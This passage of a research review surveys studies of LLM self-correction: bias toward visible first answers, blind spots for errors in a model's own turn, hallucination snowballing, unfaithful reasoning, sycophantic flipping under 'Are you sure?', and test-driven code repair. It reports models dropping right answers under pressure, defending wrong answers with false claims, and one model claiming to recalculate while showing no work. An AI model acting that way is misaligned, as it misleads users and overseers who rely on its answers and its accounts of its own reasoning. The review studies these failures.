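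| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9% | 37.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 41.3% |

GPT-4o did no better than switching answers at random would (33.3%). Mistral Large and Llama did much worse, so these two must often have repeated the rejected answer or switched to another tempting wrong one. Much of the label's benefit to them came from stopping them from changing right answers. Claude and DeepSeek-R1 beat random choice, though not by much.

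The most accurate model also had the highest recovery rate here, the reverse of Li's result. The two experiments used different models and questions, and Li did not tell the models that they were wrong, so neither result refutes the other. Tao and colleagues conclude that no single ability is always the weak one. The models struggled to notice errors in the film scores. On MalAlgoQA they noticed many of their errors, but the weaker models in particular struggled to fix them.

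### Keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones

A model that revises more freely will usually fix more errors but also spoil more right answers. Yang and colleagues call the ability to keep right answers "confidence" and the ability to correct wrong ones "critique". They tested whether prompts could improve both in Llama 3 8B, averaging the results over three sets of questions. When they asked the question again without encouraging either, the model kept 90.9% of its right answers and corrected 29.3% of its wrong ones. With a prompt encouraging confidence, it kept 96.2% of its right answers but corrected only 14.6% of its wrong ones. A prompt encouraging critique led it to correct 48.7% of its wrong answers but keep only 67.8% of its right ones.

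Adding worked examples to the prompt produced the same trade-off, but training could improve both rates. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on examples that showed a question, a first answer and the correct final answer. When every first answer in the training examples was wrong, the model learned to reverse nearly all its answers on BoolQ, the yes-or-no test. It corrected 98.9% of its wrong answers but kept only 1.3% of its right ones. When the training examples mixed right and wrong first answers, it corrected 57.8% and kept 83.7%, so revision raised its accuracy from 62.4% to 74.0%. After ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers, revision produced almost no gain.

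Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a low recovery rate does not show whether a model is sticking with a bad answer or the question is beyond its ability. A high rate may reflect repaired formatting instead of better reasoning. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separated formatting changes from reasoning changes in small and mid-sized models and attributed nearly all of the variation in revision's effect to formatting.

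### Why false alarms matter more for better models

A hypothetical example shows how accuracy after revision depends on starting accuracy and on how well errors are noticed and fixed. Suppose a critic flags 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, and the model revises only the flagged answers. It corrects 40% of the flagged wrong answers and makes 25% of the flagged right ones wrong. The table shows the results for 1,000 questions.

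| | Model starting at 80% | Model starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 120 of 200 | 60 of 100 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 48 | 24 |
| Right answers flagged | 160 of 800 | 180 of 900 |
| Right answers spoiled | 40 | 45 |
| Net change | +8 | −21 |

At the same rates, the weaker model gains accuracy and the better model loses it, with the break-even point at a starting accuracy of about 83%. Three-quarters of the better model's flags are false alarms, compared with 57% of the weaker model's.

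Even if the critic flagged every wrong answer, the stronger model would still lose accuracy, because it would correct 40 wrong answers but spoil 45 right ones. Reducing false alarms would help more. At a starting accuracy of 90%, the original critic's corrections would offset the spoiled answers if it flagged about 11% of right answers instead of 20%. At 95%, it could flag no more than about 5%.

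Tyen and colleagues gave a similar warning about their own method. They calculated that, on the task of tracking shuffled objects, it would raise accuracy to 68.6% if it started at 50%, but lower it to 92.8% if it started at 99%, even with the true location of each mistake. The 92.8% figure is rough because the estimate of harm rests on only 45 correct answers.

False alarms are also hard to avoid on difficult questions. Zhou and colleagues found that models often judge a solution by working out their own answer and comparing the two. When the model's own answer is wrong, it can reject a correct solution. On hard problems, 39.1% of the mistaken rejections involved such a wrong answer.

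## Why does a model side with its own first answer?

A model that reviews its first answer and keeps it may simply agree with it. The model is answering the same question with the same knowledge, so it will often reach the same answer again, even when that answer is wrong. Siding with an answer means favoring it because it has already been given or because it is the model's own. To measure this bias, an experimenter has to know what the model would have answered the second time without seeing its first attempt.

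### Hiding the first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, made this comparison with Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model. They asked it 2,000 two-option questions about the latitude of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees, and the model replied with a single letter. They then asked each question again, either showing the first answer or replacing it with "xx", and told the model that it could change its answer. The second request also gave the answer and accuracy of a fictional adviser, described as another language model. Depending on the trial, the adviser's answer agreed with Gemma's, contradicted it or was blank.

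Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of the trials that showed it and 32.5% of the trials that hid it. These averages cover all three kinds of advice, and most of the changes followed a contradiction. The trials with blank advice are the closest to intrinsic self-correction, because they gave the model nothing new to go on. In those trials, Gemma never changed an answer it could see. The averages imply that it changed about 12% of the answers it could not see. (Contradiction reversed 85.0% of hidden answers and agreement almost none, so an overall average of 32.5% leaves roughly 12% for the blank trials.)

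Those 12% came from chance and the altered wording of the second request, not from Gemma correcting itself. Gemma ran at temperature 1, so it sometimes picked the other letter at random. When an answer was visible, it made no such changes. Preventing them could even help a model that is usually right.

Kumaran and colleagues looked for bias in the model's confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it gave to the two letters, rescaled to match how often it was right. With the first answer hidden and the advice blank, Gemma's final confidence in that answer was on average almost exactly the same as an ideal reasoner's. With the answer visible, it was 0.21 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet seeing the answer gave the model no information about the city, because it had picked the letter from probabilities that it could work out again from the question. This is choice-supportive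 bias, which means greater confidence in an option merely because one has already chosen it.

The bias also kept Gemma from using its initial confidence to decide when to change an answer. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma changed it more often the lower that confidence had been, but when the answer was visible, it kept even low-confidence answers.

GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, showed the same preference for a visible answer. The pattern also extended beyond geography. A statistical model that Kumaran and colleagues fitted to Gemma's behaviour on general factual questions predicted how it behaved on a multiple-choice version of GSM8K.

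The experiment isolates the influence of a visible answer by removing most of ordinary self-review. Gemma wrote no reasoning or critique, and the request did not suggest that anything might be wrong. The 2023 experiment by Huang and colleagues showed that models do change their answers when told to find problems, so a rate of zero is specific to this mild request.

### Whose answer it is

Gemma evidently reread the question when its first answer was visible, rather than just copying that answer. Kumaran and colleagues tested this with a task too easy for the model to get wrong, choosing the even number from a pair, and in some trials they swapped its answer for the wrong one. Gemma reversed the answer in 74.5% of those trials, compared with 8.8% when they showed its real answer. The result also suggests a limit to the bias, since the model usually abandoned an answer that was plainly wrong.

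Another possibility was that words in the prompt outweigh facts recalled from training. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts were there as well as the first answer. The gap remained, with answers changing in 17.2% of trials when the first answer was shown and 33.2% when it was hidden.

In the most informative variation, Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the original answer came from a different language model of similar size. Gemma then changed 33.2% of the answers when they were shown in the prompt and 31.3% when they were hidden, a difference well within chance. So showing Gemma an answer made it favor that answer only when it treated the answer as its own.

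People also tend to side with their earlier choices, and Kumaran and colleagues draw on a theory in which this habit is fairly sensible. A past choice can stand in for evidence that the person has since forgotten. Someone who picked a flat last month may no longer remember every viewing, but can assume there were reasons for the choice. A model that answered with one letter has lost no such evidence, because the question is still in its context and it can weigh everything again. The theory would better justify siding with a first answer that followed a long calculation, if the model could see only the result.

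### Errors in the model's own turn

Choosing between two letters is a narrow test, and the model was invited to reconsider. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models correct mistakes unprompted. Tsui gave 14 open-weight models the same error either in their own unfinished reply, which they then continued, or in the user's message, which they then answered.

The errors came from three sets of questions. In the simplest, the question is 1 + 1 and the answer given is 3. The second set contains GSM8K problems with mistakes that GPT-4.1 planted in the reasoning. The third contains competition mathematics problems with actual wrong solutions from a version of GPT-4. A model succeeded if it ended with the right answer.

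Tsui defines the blind spot as a comparison between the two positions:

blind spot = 1 − (success rate with the error in the model's turn ÷ success rate with the error in the user's message)

The blind spot averaged 64.5% over the 14 models, which is different from the share of errors they missed. A model that recovered from 80 of 100 errors in the user's message and 28 of the same errors in its own turn would have a blind spot of 65%, though it missed 72 of the errors in its own turn. The table gives success rates averaged over the models, and the last column applies the formula to those averages.

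| Questions | Error in the model's turn | Error in the user's message | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9% | 91.0% | 45% |
| GSM8K with planted errors | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79% |
| Competition problems | 20.0% | 62.0% | 68% |

The models could therefore work out the right answer to most of the GSM8K problems when the error was someone else's, so lack of knowledge can't explain the gap. Adding the word "Wait" after the error also removed most of the gap. That result is part of the evidence on training.

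But the two positions differ in more than whose answer it appears to be. A user's message calls for a reply, and the natural reply is an answer to the question. A model's own reply that already reads "The answer is 3" looks finished, so the most likely continuation is to stop. Empty continuations, which Tsui counts as failures to correct, were common in Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral Small. Success on the trivial questions ranged from 97.6% for Llama 4 Scout to 0.4% for Qwen3-14B. Qwen3-14B's failures on sums like 1 + 1 probably come more from ending its turn than from treating the wrong answer as correct.

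In this experiment, Tsui placed the errors in the models' turns, so a model's "own" errors were not ones it had made. The comparison is fair because every model faced identical mistakes, but it shows how a model treats text that appears in its own turns, not how it treats the mistakes it makes naturally. No one asked the models to check anything, so the blind spot measures spontaneous correction. A model with a large blind spot could still review its work well on request.

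### Moving the claim out of the model's reasoning

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) did ask the model to check its reasoning. They first inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into that reasoning and kept only the tasks in which the model carried on for two turns without correcting it. Chat software labels every stretch of text with a role, such as the user, the model, a tool that returns a result, or the system, which carries background instructions. In some trials, before asking for the check, the researchers repeated the claim, character for character, in a user message, a tool's response, or a system message that presented it as the model's stored memory.

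A trial counted as a success if the model named the claim and rejected it. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of the external labels raised the success rate by a statistically significant amount. The best label in each of those ten combinations added between 23 and 93 percentage points. Llama-3.3-70B rejected none of the arithmetic claims when they appeared in its own reasoning, but it rejected 26 of 30 when they were presented as memory.

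Each condition contained only 30 tasks, so one task changes a rate by 3.3 percentage points. Taking the best of four relabelled conditions in each setting also slightly inflates the effect. Still, many of the differences are too large for either problem to explain, and the effect remained significant in nine of the ten settings after correcting for multiple comparisons.

Repeating a claim draws the model's attention to it, and that alone might have been enough to help. Chen and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-72B on arithmetic by varying how the claim reappeared.

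| How the false claim reappeared | Named and rejected, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Not repeated | 5 |
| Again inside the model's own reasoning | 7 |
| In square brackets, without a role label | 10 |
| In a system message, under a nonsense tag | 9 |
| In a user message | 13 |
| In a system message, tagged as a note | 15 |
| In a system message, tagged as memory | 21 |

Repetition inside the model's reasoning hardly helped, so pointing alone was not enough. The results give weaker support to the claim that the role label is what matters, because a system message with a meaningless tag did no better than square brackets, while the same role with the tag "memory" did far better. The source implied by the tag seems to have mattered at least as much as the role. The best label also differed between models and tasks. The "memory" label usually worked best for arithmetic, and a user message for logic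 puzzles.

Chen and colleagues scored final answers in two of the 12 settings and found no significant change in either. When the claim reappeared as memory, Qwen went from 23 right answers out of 30 to 24. Llama went from 21 to 17, even though its open rejections of false claims rose from none to 26. Both models had usually been working out the right answer already and ignoring the false claim without saying so. With the tool label, Llama likewise gave 26 right answers while openly rejecting only one claim.

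Chen and colleagues conclude that models lack "addressability", the ability to pick out one statement in their own reasoning and treat it as something to reject. When told to distrust its earlier reasoning, Qwen recomputed the answer without saying which line had been wrong, which supports this conclusion. An error that the model avoids without identifying it is a problem for anyone auditing the reasoning, though relabelling offers little to someone who wants more right answers. The tasks included only cases in which the model had already failed to flag the claim, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. In a small check, DeepSeek-R1 flagged every claim under every label, so relabelling could not raise its rate.

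### Arguing for a verdict already given

None of these experiments depends on the model justifying its answer. Gemma's bias appeared even in a one-letter reply. But a critique consists of reasons, and a model can write reasons to fit a verdict it has already given. Such rationalisation could make self-review unreliable even in a model with no bias toward its first answer.

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) found that two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and the version of GPT-3.5 then used in ChatGPT, sided with their own first answers. They wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions that a model can't reliably answer in one step. A third were about whether a number was prime. Others were about whether a chain of flights connected two cities, or whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college. Both models nearly always began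 with "Yes" or "No" and explained afterwards. GPT-3.5 was right 39.9% of the time and GPT-4 only 16.6%.

Zhang and colleagues took the false claims that each model had made when explaining its wrong answers and asked the same model about them in a new conversation. GPT-4 had said that 9,677 was not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685. When asked separately whether 13 divides 9,677, it said no. GPT-3.5 recognised 67% of its false claims, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The researchers call this snowballing, because committing to a wrong answer leads the model to make further errors that it would otherwise have avoided.

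Asking the models to think step by step removed every error on the senator questions and most errors on the others. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining errors again involved claims it could recognise as false. An early mistake in the reasoning can evidently lead a model to make further false claims, just as an early "Yes" can.

Snowballing happens within a single response, so it does not test self-review. The recognition rates have the same weakness as Li's detection rates, because every claim the researchers put back to the models was false. The separate questions were also easier, since checking one factor takes less work than deciding whether a number is prime. Still, the experiment shows that a model can give a false reason even when it has the knowledge to reject it. If a critic gives its verdict first, the reasons that follow are poor evidence for it. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5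 tended to review answers in that order.

A model rationalises its latest verdict, whether that verdict is for or against its original answer. A critic that opens by calling a right answer wrong will go on to find fault with it just as fluently as it would have defended the answer.

Models can also describe an option too favourably after choosing it. In *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how models assign good and bad features to options they have chosen and rejected. On a measure where zero means no bias, the bias towards the chosen option was 0.32 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.12 for GPT-4o and 0.06 for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers attribute this bias to training text in which favourable reasons tend to appear alongside whatever was chosen. Fine-tuning on 2,500 specially built examples brought the bias close to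 zero in all four models they tested.

The details of that result support the supposed cause less well than the overall result suggests. Some of the training examples had the model assess the same feature once as part of a chosen option and once as part of a rejected one, which targets the supposed cause directly. Trained on those alone, GPT-4o-mini became slightly more biased than before, at 0.36. Training only on the other examples, which taught it to answer from the listed facts, cut the bias to 0.15. Combining the two worked best. Better attention to the facts may have contributed more than any weakening of the link between choice and praise.

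A broader reason to be wary of a model's critique of itself is that its reasoning can be unfaithful, meaning that the reasons it states differ from what its answer depends on. Turpin, Michael and colleagues documented such gaps in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), and Chen, Benton and colleagues extended the finding to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). A critique that looks sound may therefore not be what led the model to keep or change its answer, although a model can reach a good verdict and still describe its grounds badly.

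A candid explanation of an error doesn't guarantee better judgment either. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, had six models match three short handwritten texts to the writers' ages and genders, then gave them the correct answers and asked for an explanation. One model named its own stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations, but it was also the least accurate and most confident of the six. This is a case study of three texts on one topic, and each session started afresh, so an insight in one could not improve the next.

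### Preferring one's own work

Models show the same bias when they grade work instead of answering questions. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models rate code more favourably when they have just written it than when they are shown the same code afresh.

A model's preference between its own work and someone else's is harder to interpret, because the two pieces of work differ. The research group Epoch AI has been testing models on tasks from its staff's own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that the graders apply the standards they expect of human work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six recent models in a later round met the standard for an employee, and that the models preferred their own output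 to better human work.

This shows that the problem reaches the strongest public models and practical tasks, and it rules out the explanation that their work deserved to win. But the models need not be favouring their work because it is their own. The same weakness of taste could produce both the poor work and the poor judgment. For example, a model that doesn't notice when a chart is cluttered will draw cluttered charts and see no advantage in a person's cleaner one. To detect favouritism, an experimenter would have to switch the authors' names and see whether the preference followed the name or the work.

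### Familiarity, role, training and consistency

Khullar and colleagues describe two earlier findings that could explain why a model prefers its own work, even if it has no concept of ownership. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 can recognise text it has written and linked this recognition to the preference. Wataoka and colleagues (2024) traced the preference to familiarity. Models give higher scores to text they can easily predict, and a model can easily predict its own text almost by definition.

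Familiarity fits Epoch AI's result well enough but fits the others badly. A single letter has no style to recognise, and Gemma's bias towards the letter disappeared when it was told that another model had chosen it. Tsui's models missed errors in their own turns even when GPT-4.1 or a simple program had written the text, which was therefore no more familiar there than it would have been elsewhere.

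The conversational role explains these results better, because moving the same words between roles was enough to change how models treated them. But the role label is only part of the cause. One sentence about where an answer came from removed Gemma's bias, and a system message had much less effect on Qwen when the message's tag was meaningless. Models seem to respond to everything in the prompt that suggests whose statement they are reading.

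The role probably matters because of how models are trained. Tsui argues that people write polished answers for models to imitate, so models rarely see a speaker stop and take something back. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm" at the start of sentences in public collections of training examples. In the ordinary collections, only about 5% to 10% of responses contained any. In two large collections generated by reasoning models, the typical response contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. Reasoning models had small blind spots or none, which fits this explanation.

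The count is only suggestive. Responses from reasoning models are long, so they would contain more of these words even at the same rate per page, and "However" often introduces a contrast instead of a correction. A shortage of examples also can't fully explain the bias, because o1-preview had learned to reason at length and still favoured the answers in its context.

The remaining explanation is consistency. Zhang and colleagues propose that models produce claims that fit an earlier error because training teaches them to continue a text coherently. But that alone would make a model stick to another model's answer in the prompt as firmly as to its own, and Gemma stuck to its own more firmly.

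Consistency is a better explanation when combined with role and training. In ordinary writing, speakers usually stand by their own answers, while others are free to object. A model trained on such text could learn to stay consistent with its own earlier turns and to treat other people's statements as open to challenge. This account fits the shown-or-hidden result, the blind spot and the relabelling effect, but it remains an inference. A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one on text full of retractions and one on text without them, and compare how often each keeps its first answer.

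The bias only partly explains why intrinsic self-correction fails, because a model without it would still have to find a better answer. When Tao and colleagues had models reconsider their answers, the instructions attributed those answers to another annotator. Judging by Gemma's behaviour, that should have weakened or removed the bias, but reconsidering still didn't reliably make the models more accurate.

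Sycophancy usually means that a model agrees with a user at the expense of the truth. "Sycophancy towards oneself" fits only some of the cases here. It fits when a model gives a claim more credit just because the model wrote it, as when Gemma sticks to its own letter or a model gives higher ratings to code it has just written. It fits the blind spot poorly, since a model that ends its turn after a wrong sum has not praised anything. In snowballing, the model defends an answer it has just given without first reviewing it. And a model that prefers its own mediocre chart may be unable to see what is wrong with it.

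Even where the name fits, it describes the behaviour without explaining it. Researchers commonly trace ordinary sycophancy to training on human approval, which can reward a model for pleasing the user, but there is no equally obvious reward for favouring its own answers. A model that favours its own answers should also keep them under pressure, but Gemma gave up 39.2% of its visible answers when the invented adviser disagreed.

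## Why does the same model also give up answers that were right?

Even a model that favours its own answers, and sometimes keeps wrong ones, can give up right ones in another conversation. When Huang and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to find problems with its answers, its accuracy on CommonSenseQA halved in one round.

### A request to check is also a hint

People rarely ask "Are you sure?" about an answer they accept, so the question is some evidence that the answer is wrong. A model trained on human conversation may learn to treat it that way. In intrinsic self-correction, however, software sends the same request after every answer, so the request is not evidence that any particular answer is wrong.

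Yielding to the view that a request seems to imply is a form of sycophancy. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sycophancy, in which a model drops a correct answer because the user objected without offering new evidence, from a reasonable change of mind. The user doesn't have to state an opinion, because a model can take "Are you sure?" to mean that the user thinks the answer is wrong, and drop the answer even if the user doesn't think so.

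### From FlipFlop to current models

Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) measured this behaviour in *Are You Sure?* with the FlipFlop experiment. A simulated user asked a model a question with a fixed set of possible answers, then challenged its answer, and the researchers recorded whether the model kept it. They tested ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on seven tasks with five challenges. They left out any task on which a model did little better than guessing, because it would have had few right answers to give up.

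On average, the models changed 46% of their answers and lost 17 points of accuracy. But these averages include challenges that openly dispute the answer, which reduced accuracy much more than a bare question did.

| Challenge | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you absolutely certain about that?" | 21.4% | 30.6% | −7.2 |
| "Are you sure?" | 24.8% | 36.4% | −8.1 |
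| User with a PhD in linguistics disagrees | 43.9% | 57.8% | −17.9 |
| User's teacher said the answer was wrong | 52.2% | 64.2% | −22.8 |
| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 54.4% | 68.9% | −22.9 |

Adding "I don't think so" to "Are you sure?" nearly tripled the loss. Random variation can't explain these changes, because the models always picked the most probable word.

In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) ran a similar test on newer models, using 200 reasoning and mathematics questions. They tested each challenge separately on the same first answers. The table shows how many answers were right, with recoveries and harmful flips in brackets.

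| Model | First answer | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 (+7, −2) | 166 (+11, −14) |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 (+6, −72) | 114 (+11, −30) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 (+10, −9) | 49 (+11, −93) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 (+12, −6) | 77 (+18, −14) |

Asking "Are you sure?" no longer makes every model's answers worse, but GPT-5.2 gave up more than half of its right answers when asked. It gave up far fewer when told "You are wrong!", while Claude gave up more after "You are wrong!" than after "Are you sure?" The two challenges therefore seem to differ in more than strength, since the blunter one would otherwise have done more damage to both models. Saadat and Nemzer suggest that different phrases trigger different habits learned in training. GPT-5.2's losses also depend heavily on the set-up, since it lost only about one point in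 the test by Tao and colleagues.

A model might change some answers even without a challenge, because it answers twice. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, controlled for this by replaying each conversation without the challenge and subtracting the changes that still occurred. They asked models whether the narrators of 240 short accounts had acted wrongly. Across ten recent models, "Are you sure?" increased the share of changed answers by an average of only 2 to 3 percentage points, compared with 12 to 13 when the user stated the opposite opinion. An eleventh model, GPT-6 Astra, changed its usual answer in 2 of 24,000 replays. These moral questions have no answer key, so the figures measure how easily models give way but not how much accuracy they lose.

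The models that gave way most to a stated opinion were not the ones that gave way most to a plain challenge, so a single sycophancy score can be misleading. Unlike a plain challenge, an opinion names an answer to switch to. When Gupta and colleagues added a named answer to an otherwise identical objection, three small models gave that answer 14 to 50 points more often, depending on the model and test. Some of that increase probably comes from the measure, because a model that gives up its answer without a suggestion can pick a different wrong one, which doesn't count as following the user.

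### Five instructions for the same first answers

The wording of the request also matters when an automated procedure sends it. Zhang tested five instructions on 11 models, using yes-or-no questions from BoolQ and holding each model's first answers fixed. Two instructions encouraged the model to switch its answer and two encouraged it to keep it, with one in each pair more forceful than the other. The fifth was neutral.

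All five instructions lowered average accuracy, and the neutral wording lowered it least. Stronger encouragement to switch added more harmful flips than recoveries, as expected when most first answers are right. Why encouraging the model to stay did more harm than the neutral wording is less clear. The neutral instruction was also cautious, since it told the model to change its answer only if the passage clearly contradicted that answer. Zhang gives no margins of error for these averages, so the order of the five instructions is less certain than the finding that none of them helped.

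Liu and colleagues did find small gains from careful wording on other questions. Models make few errors on BoolQ that they could correct, but they also see the relevant passage at both attempts, so forgotten facts can't explain the losses. Reconsidering often reduced the probability that one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, assigned to the correct answer.

### Wavering inside the model

In *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*, a separate group, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), looked for signs of this inside the network. They also used BoolQ and followed every answer with "Are you sure? Think and answer again." Llama-3.1-8B gave up 58.8% of its right answers, GPT-4o 11.3% and o1-preview 13.2%. When they repeated the request for ten rounds, GPT-3.5 changed its answer more than six times on 81.3% of the questions.

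A language model processes text through a series of layers, and researchers can translate each layer's state into a provisional answer. Zhang and colleagues did this for three Llama models and tracked whether "yes" or "no" was ahead at each layer. The leading answer changed with an average frequency of 8.3% while the models produced their first answers and 14.1% while they reconsidered.

In Llama-3-8B, the layer-by-layer curves were almost the same after "Are you sure?" as after "You are wrong." The researchers conclude that the polite question has much the same effect as a flat denial. But the curves might be similar after any second request, so a follow-up that implied no doubt would be a useful comparison. The conclusion also can't hold for every model, given how differently Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to the two challenges in 2026.

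To find out which part of the conversation most influenced the final answer, Zhang and colleagues deleted one part at a time and measured how the answer's probability changed. The request to reconsider was most often the strongest influence when a model had dropped a right answer, while the original question usually mattered more when it had kept one. The researchers attribute the dropped answers to recency bias, a tendency to give too much weight to the end of the prompt.

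They tested this explanation by repeating the question after the request, so that the question came last. The share of right answers that GPT-4o gave up fell from 11.3% to 6.0%, and GPT-3.5's fell from 34.0% to 23.1%. Llama-3.1-8B still gave up 52.8%, down from 58.8%, so recency can explain only part of its behaviour.

When a model kept a right answer, its own earlier answer was never the strongest influence. This seems to conflict with the bias towards a visible first answer, but the method ranks the influences, and an answer that never ranks first may still add to the model's confidence.

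### How much should a disagreement count?

A model should sometimes change its answer when an adviser disagrees. To judge how much the disagreement should shift Gemma's confidence, Kumaran and colleagues compared the model with an ideal observer, a hypothetical reasoner that updates its confidence by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The ideal observer starts with Gemma's own confidence and assumes the fictional adviser is as accurate as stated.

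Suppose Gemma is 80% confident in option B, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time chooses A. In 100 such cases, B is right in 80, and the adviser wrongly chooses A in 24 of them. A is right in the other 20, and the adviser chooses it in 14. The adviser therefore chooses A in 38 cases, and B is still right in 24 of those, or 63%. As a formula:

P(B is right, given that the adviser chose A) = (0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

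The ideal observer's confidence falls by 17 points, but it still chooses B. If the adviser had also chosen B, the same method would raise the observer's confidence to 90%.

When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as the ideal observer's after contrary advice. After supporting advice it moved 1.095 times as far, close to ideal. In the example, these averages would lower Gemma's confidence from 80% to about 37% after a disagreement, enough to make it switch answers, and raise it to about 91% after an agreement.

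The ideal observer switches only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. Gemma switched at much higher levels of confidence.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal observer switches below | Gemma usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% confidence | 77% confidence |
| 60% | 60% confidence | 92% confidence |
| 70% | 70% confidence | 96% confidence |

The top row is the most telling because the disagreement should have had no effect. With two options, an adviser who is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, and Gemma was told this in the prompt. GPT-4o also gave contrary advice too much weight.

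Kumaran and colleagues argue that this is more than simple sycophancy, which they would expect to exaggerate the model's response to agreement as well as disagreement. But if sycophancy means giving way to objections, as Gupta and colleagues use the word, it would produce an excessive response to disagreement alone. A better reason for caution about calling this sycophancy is that the disagreement came from another model, not the user. Training on human approval may still have taught Gemma to defer to objections in general. Kumaran and colleagues consider this possible but did not test it.

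### Which tendency wins

Gemma remained oversensitive to disagreement even when it could see its first answer. Contrary advice still had about twice the effect it should have had, but seeing the answer added about 21 points of confidence. In the example, Gemma's confidence would start at 80%, fall 34 points because of the advice and rise 21 from seeing the answer, ending at 67%. Gemma would keep B, with confidence close to the ideal 63%, because the two errors nearly cancelled out. Across all trials with contrary advice, Gemma's confidence in its first answer was on average 30 points too low when the answer was hidden and 9 points too high when it was visible.

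Whether the model keeps its answer therefore depends partly on whether it can see that answer and partly on whether the prompt implies doubt. When Gemma could see its answer and the prompt gave no advice beyond mentioning that it could change it, Gemma always kept it. An instruction to find problems makes a model more likely to change its answer.

A model's confidence also affects how readily it gives up an answer. Huang and Zhang drew 21 answers from each model to every moral question to see how settled its judgment was. Telling the model "I don't think your answer is right" had an effect about 37 points larger on questions where at least four of the 21 answers differed from the rest than on questions where all 21 agreed.

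Giving up doubted answers would help if most of them were wrong. On yes-or-no questions, a model that starts at 84% accuracy has to reverse its wrong answers at more than five times the rate of its right ones to break even. GPT-4o started at 84% in the BoolQ test by Zhang and colleagues, and its accuracy figures imply that it reversed about 29% of its wrong answers and 11% of its right ones, a ratio of 2.6. Llama-3.1-8B reversed about 67% of its wrong answers and 59% of its right ones, so whether an answer was right made little difference to whether the model reversed it.

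A challenge can also lead a model to redo its work. Huang and Zhang tested this by asking models whether a counter would end above or below a given number after a long calculation. Without a challenge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out new calculations in 15% of its replies. Under four of the six polite challenges, it did so in 70% to 91%, and most of those replies ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually switched without showing any work, and when the user stated the opposite view, it gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. In one case, the user disagreed after Haiku had correctly answered that the counter would end below 93.5. Haiku said it was recalculating carefully, but it showed no calculation and gave a new total of 94 instead of the correct 87.

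## What does running the code add?

When a model's answer is a program, a computer can check it by running it, without relying on the model's own judgment. Researchers call the information from a run, such as an error message or a failed test, execution feedback.

In the usual repair loop, the model writes a program and software runs it on tests. If a test fails, the model reads the result, explains the fault and rewrites the program. The software then runs the tests again.

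### Two bugs and one test

Suppose the task is to write a function that takes a list of bus departure times, in minutes, and returns the average gap between them. The task comes with one test. For departures at 0, 10 and 30 minutes the gaps are 10 and 20, so the function should return 15. The model writes this:

```python
def average_gap(times):
    gaps = []
    for i in range(len(times)):
        gaps.append(times[i + 1] - times[i])
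    return sum(gaps) / len(times)
```

The program crashes on the test, and Python reports "list index out of range" at line 4. The model can work out that the loop goes one step too far, because no departure follows the last one. It shortens the loop by changing line 3 to `for i in range(len(times) - 1):`.

On the second run the program finishes but returns 10, and the feedback is "expected 15, got 10", this time without a line number. The model has to work out that the program divided the sum of the gaps, 30, by three, the number of departures, instead of by two, the number of gaps. It replaces `len(times)` in the last line with `len(gaps)`. The function returns 15, and the loop stops.

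In intrinsic self-correction, the model would have had to find both bugs by reading. Here the verdict came from a crash and then from a comparison of two numbers, so neither a preference for its own work nor the doubt implied by a request to check could affect it. The test also provided a counterexample, a specific input on which the program fails, and the crash gave the model a line to start from. (The line that crashes isn't always the faulty one.)

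The loop also stops once a program passes the test, so the model has no chance to spoil it with another revision. But the loop can stop too early. The repaired function divides by zero and crashes on a list with only one departure, which the test doesn't try.

Huang and colleagues object to oracle labels because someone who has the answer doesn't need the model. This objection is weaker for tests. A person can work out that those three departures should give 15 without knowing how to write the function, and programmers often have tests before they have a program that passes them. The objection still partly applies when the tests that guide the repair also decide the final score.

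### Self-Debug with and without tests

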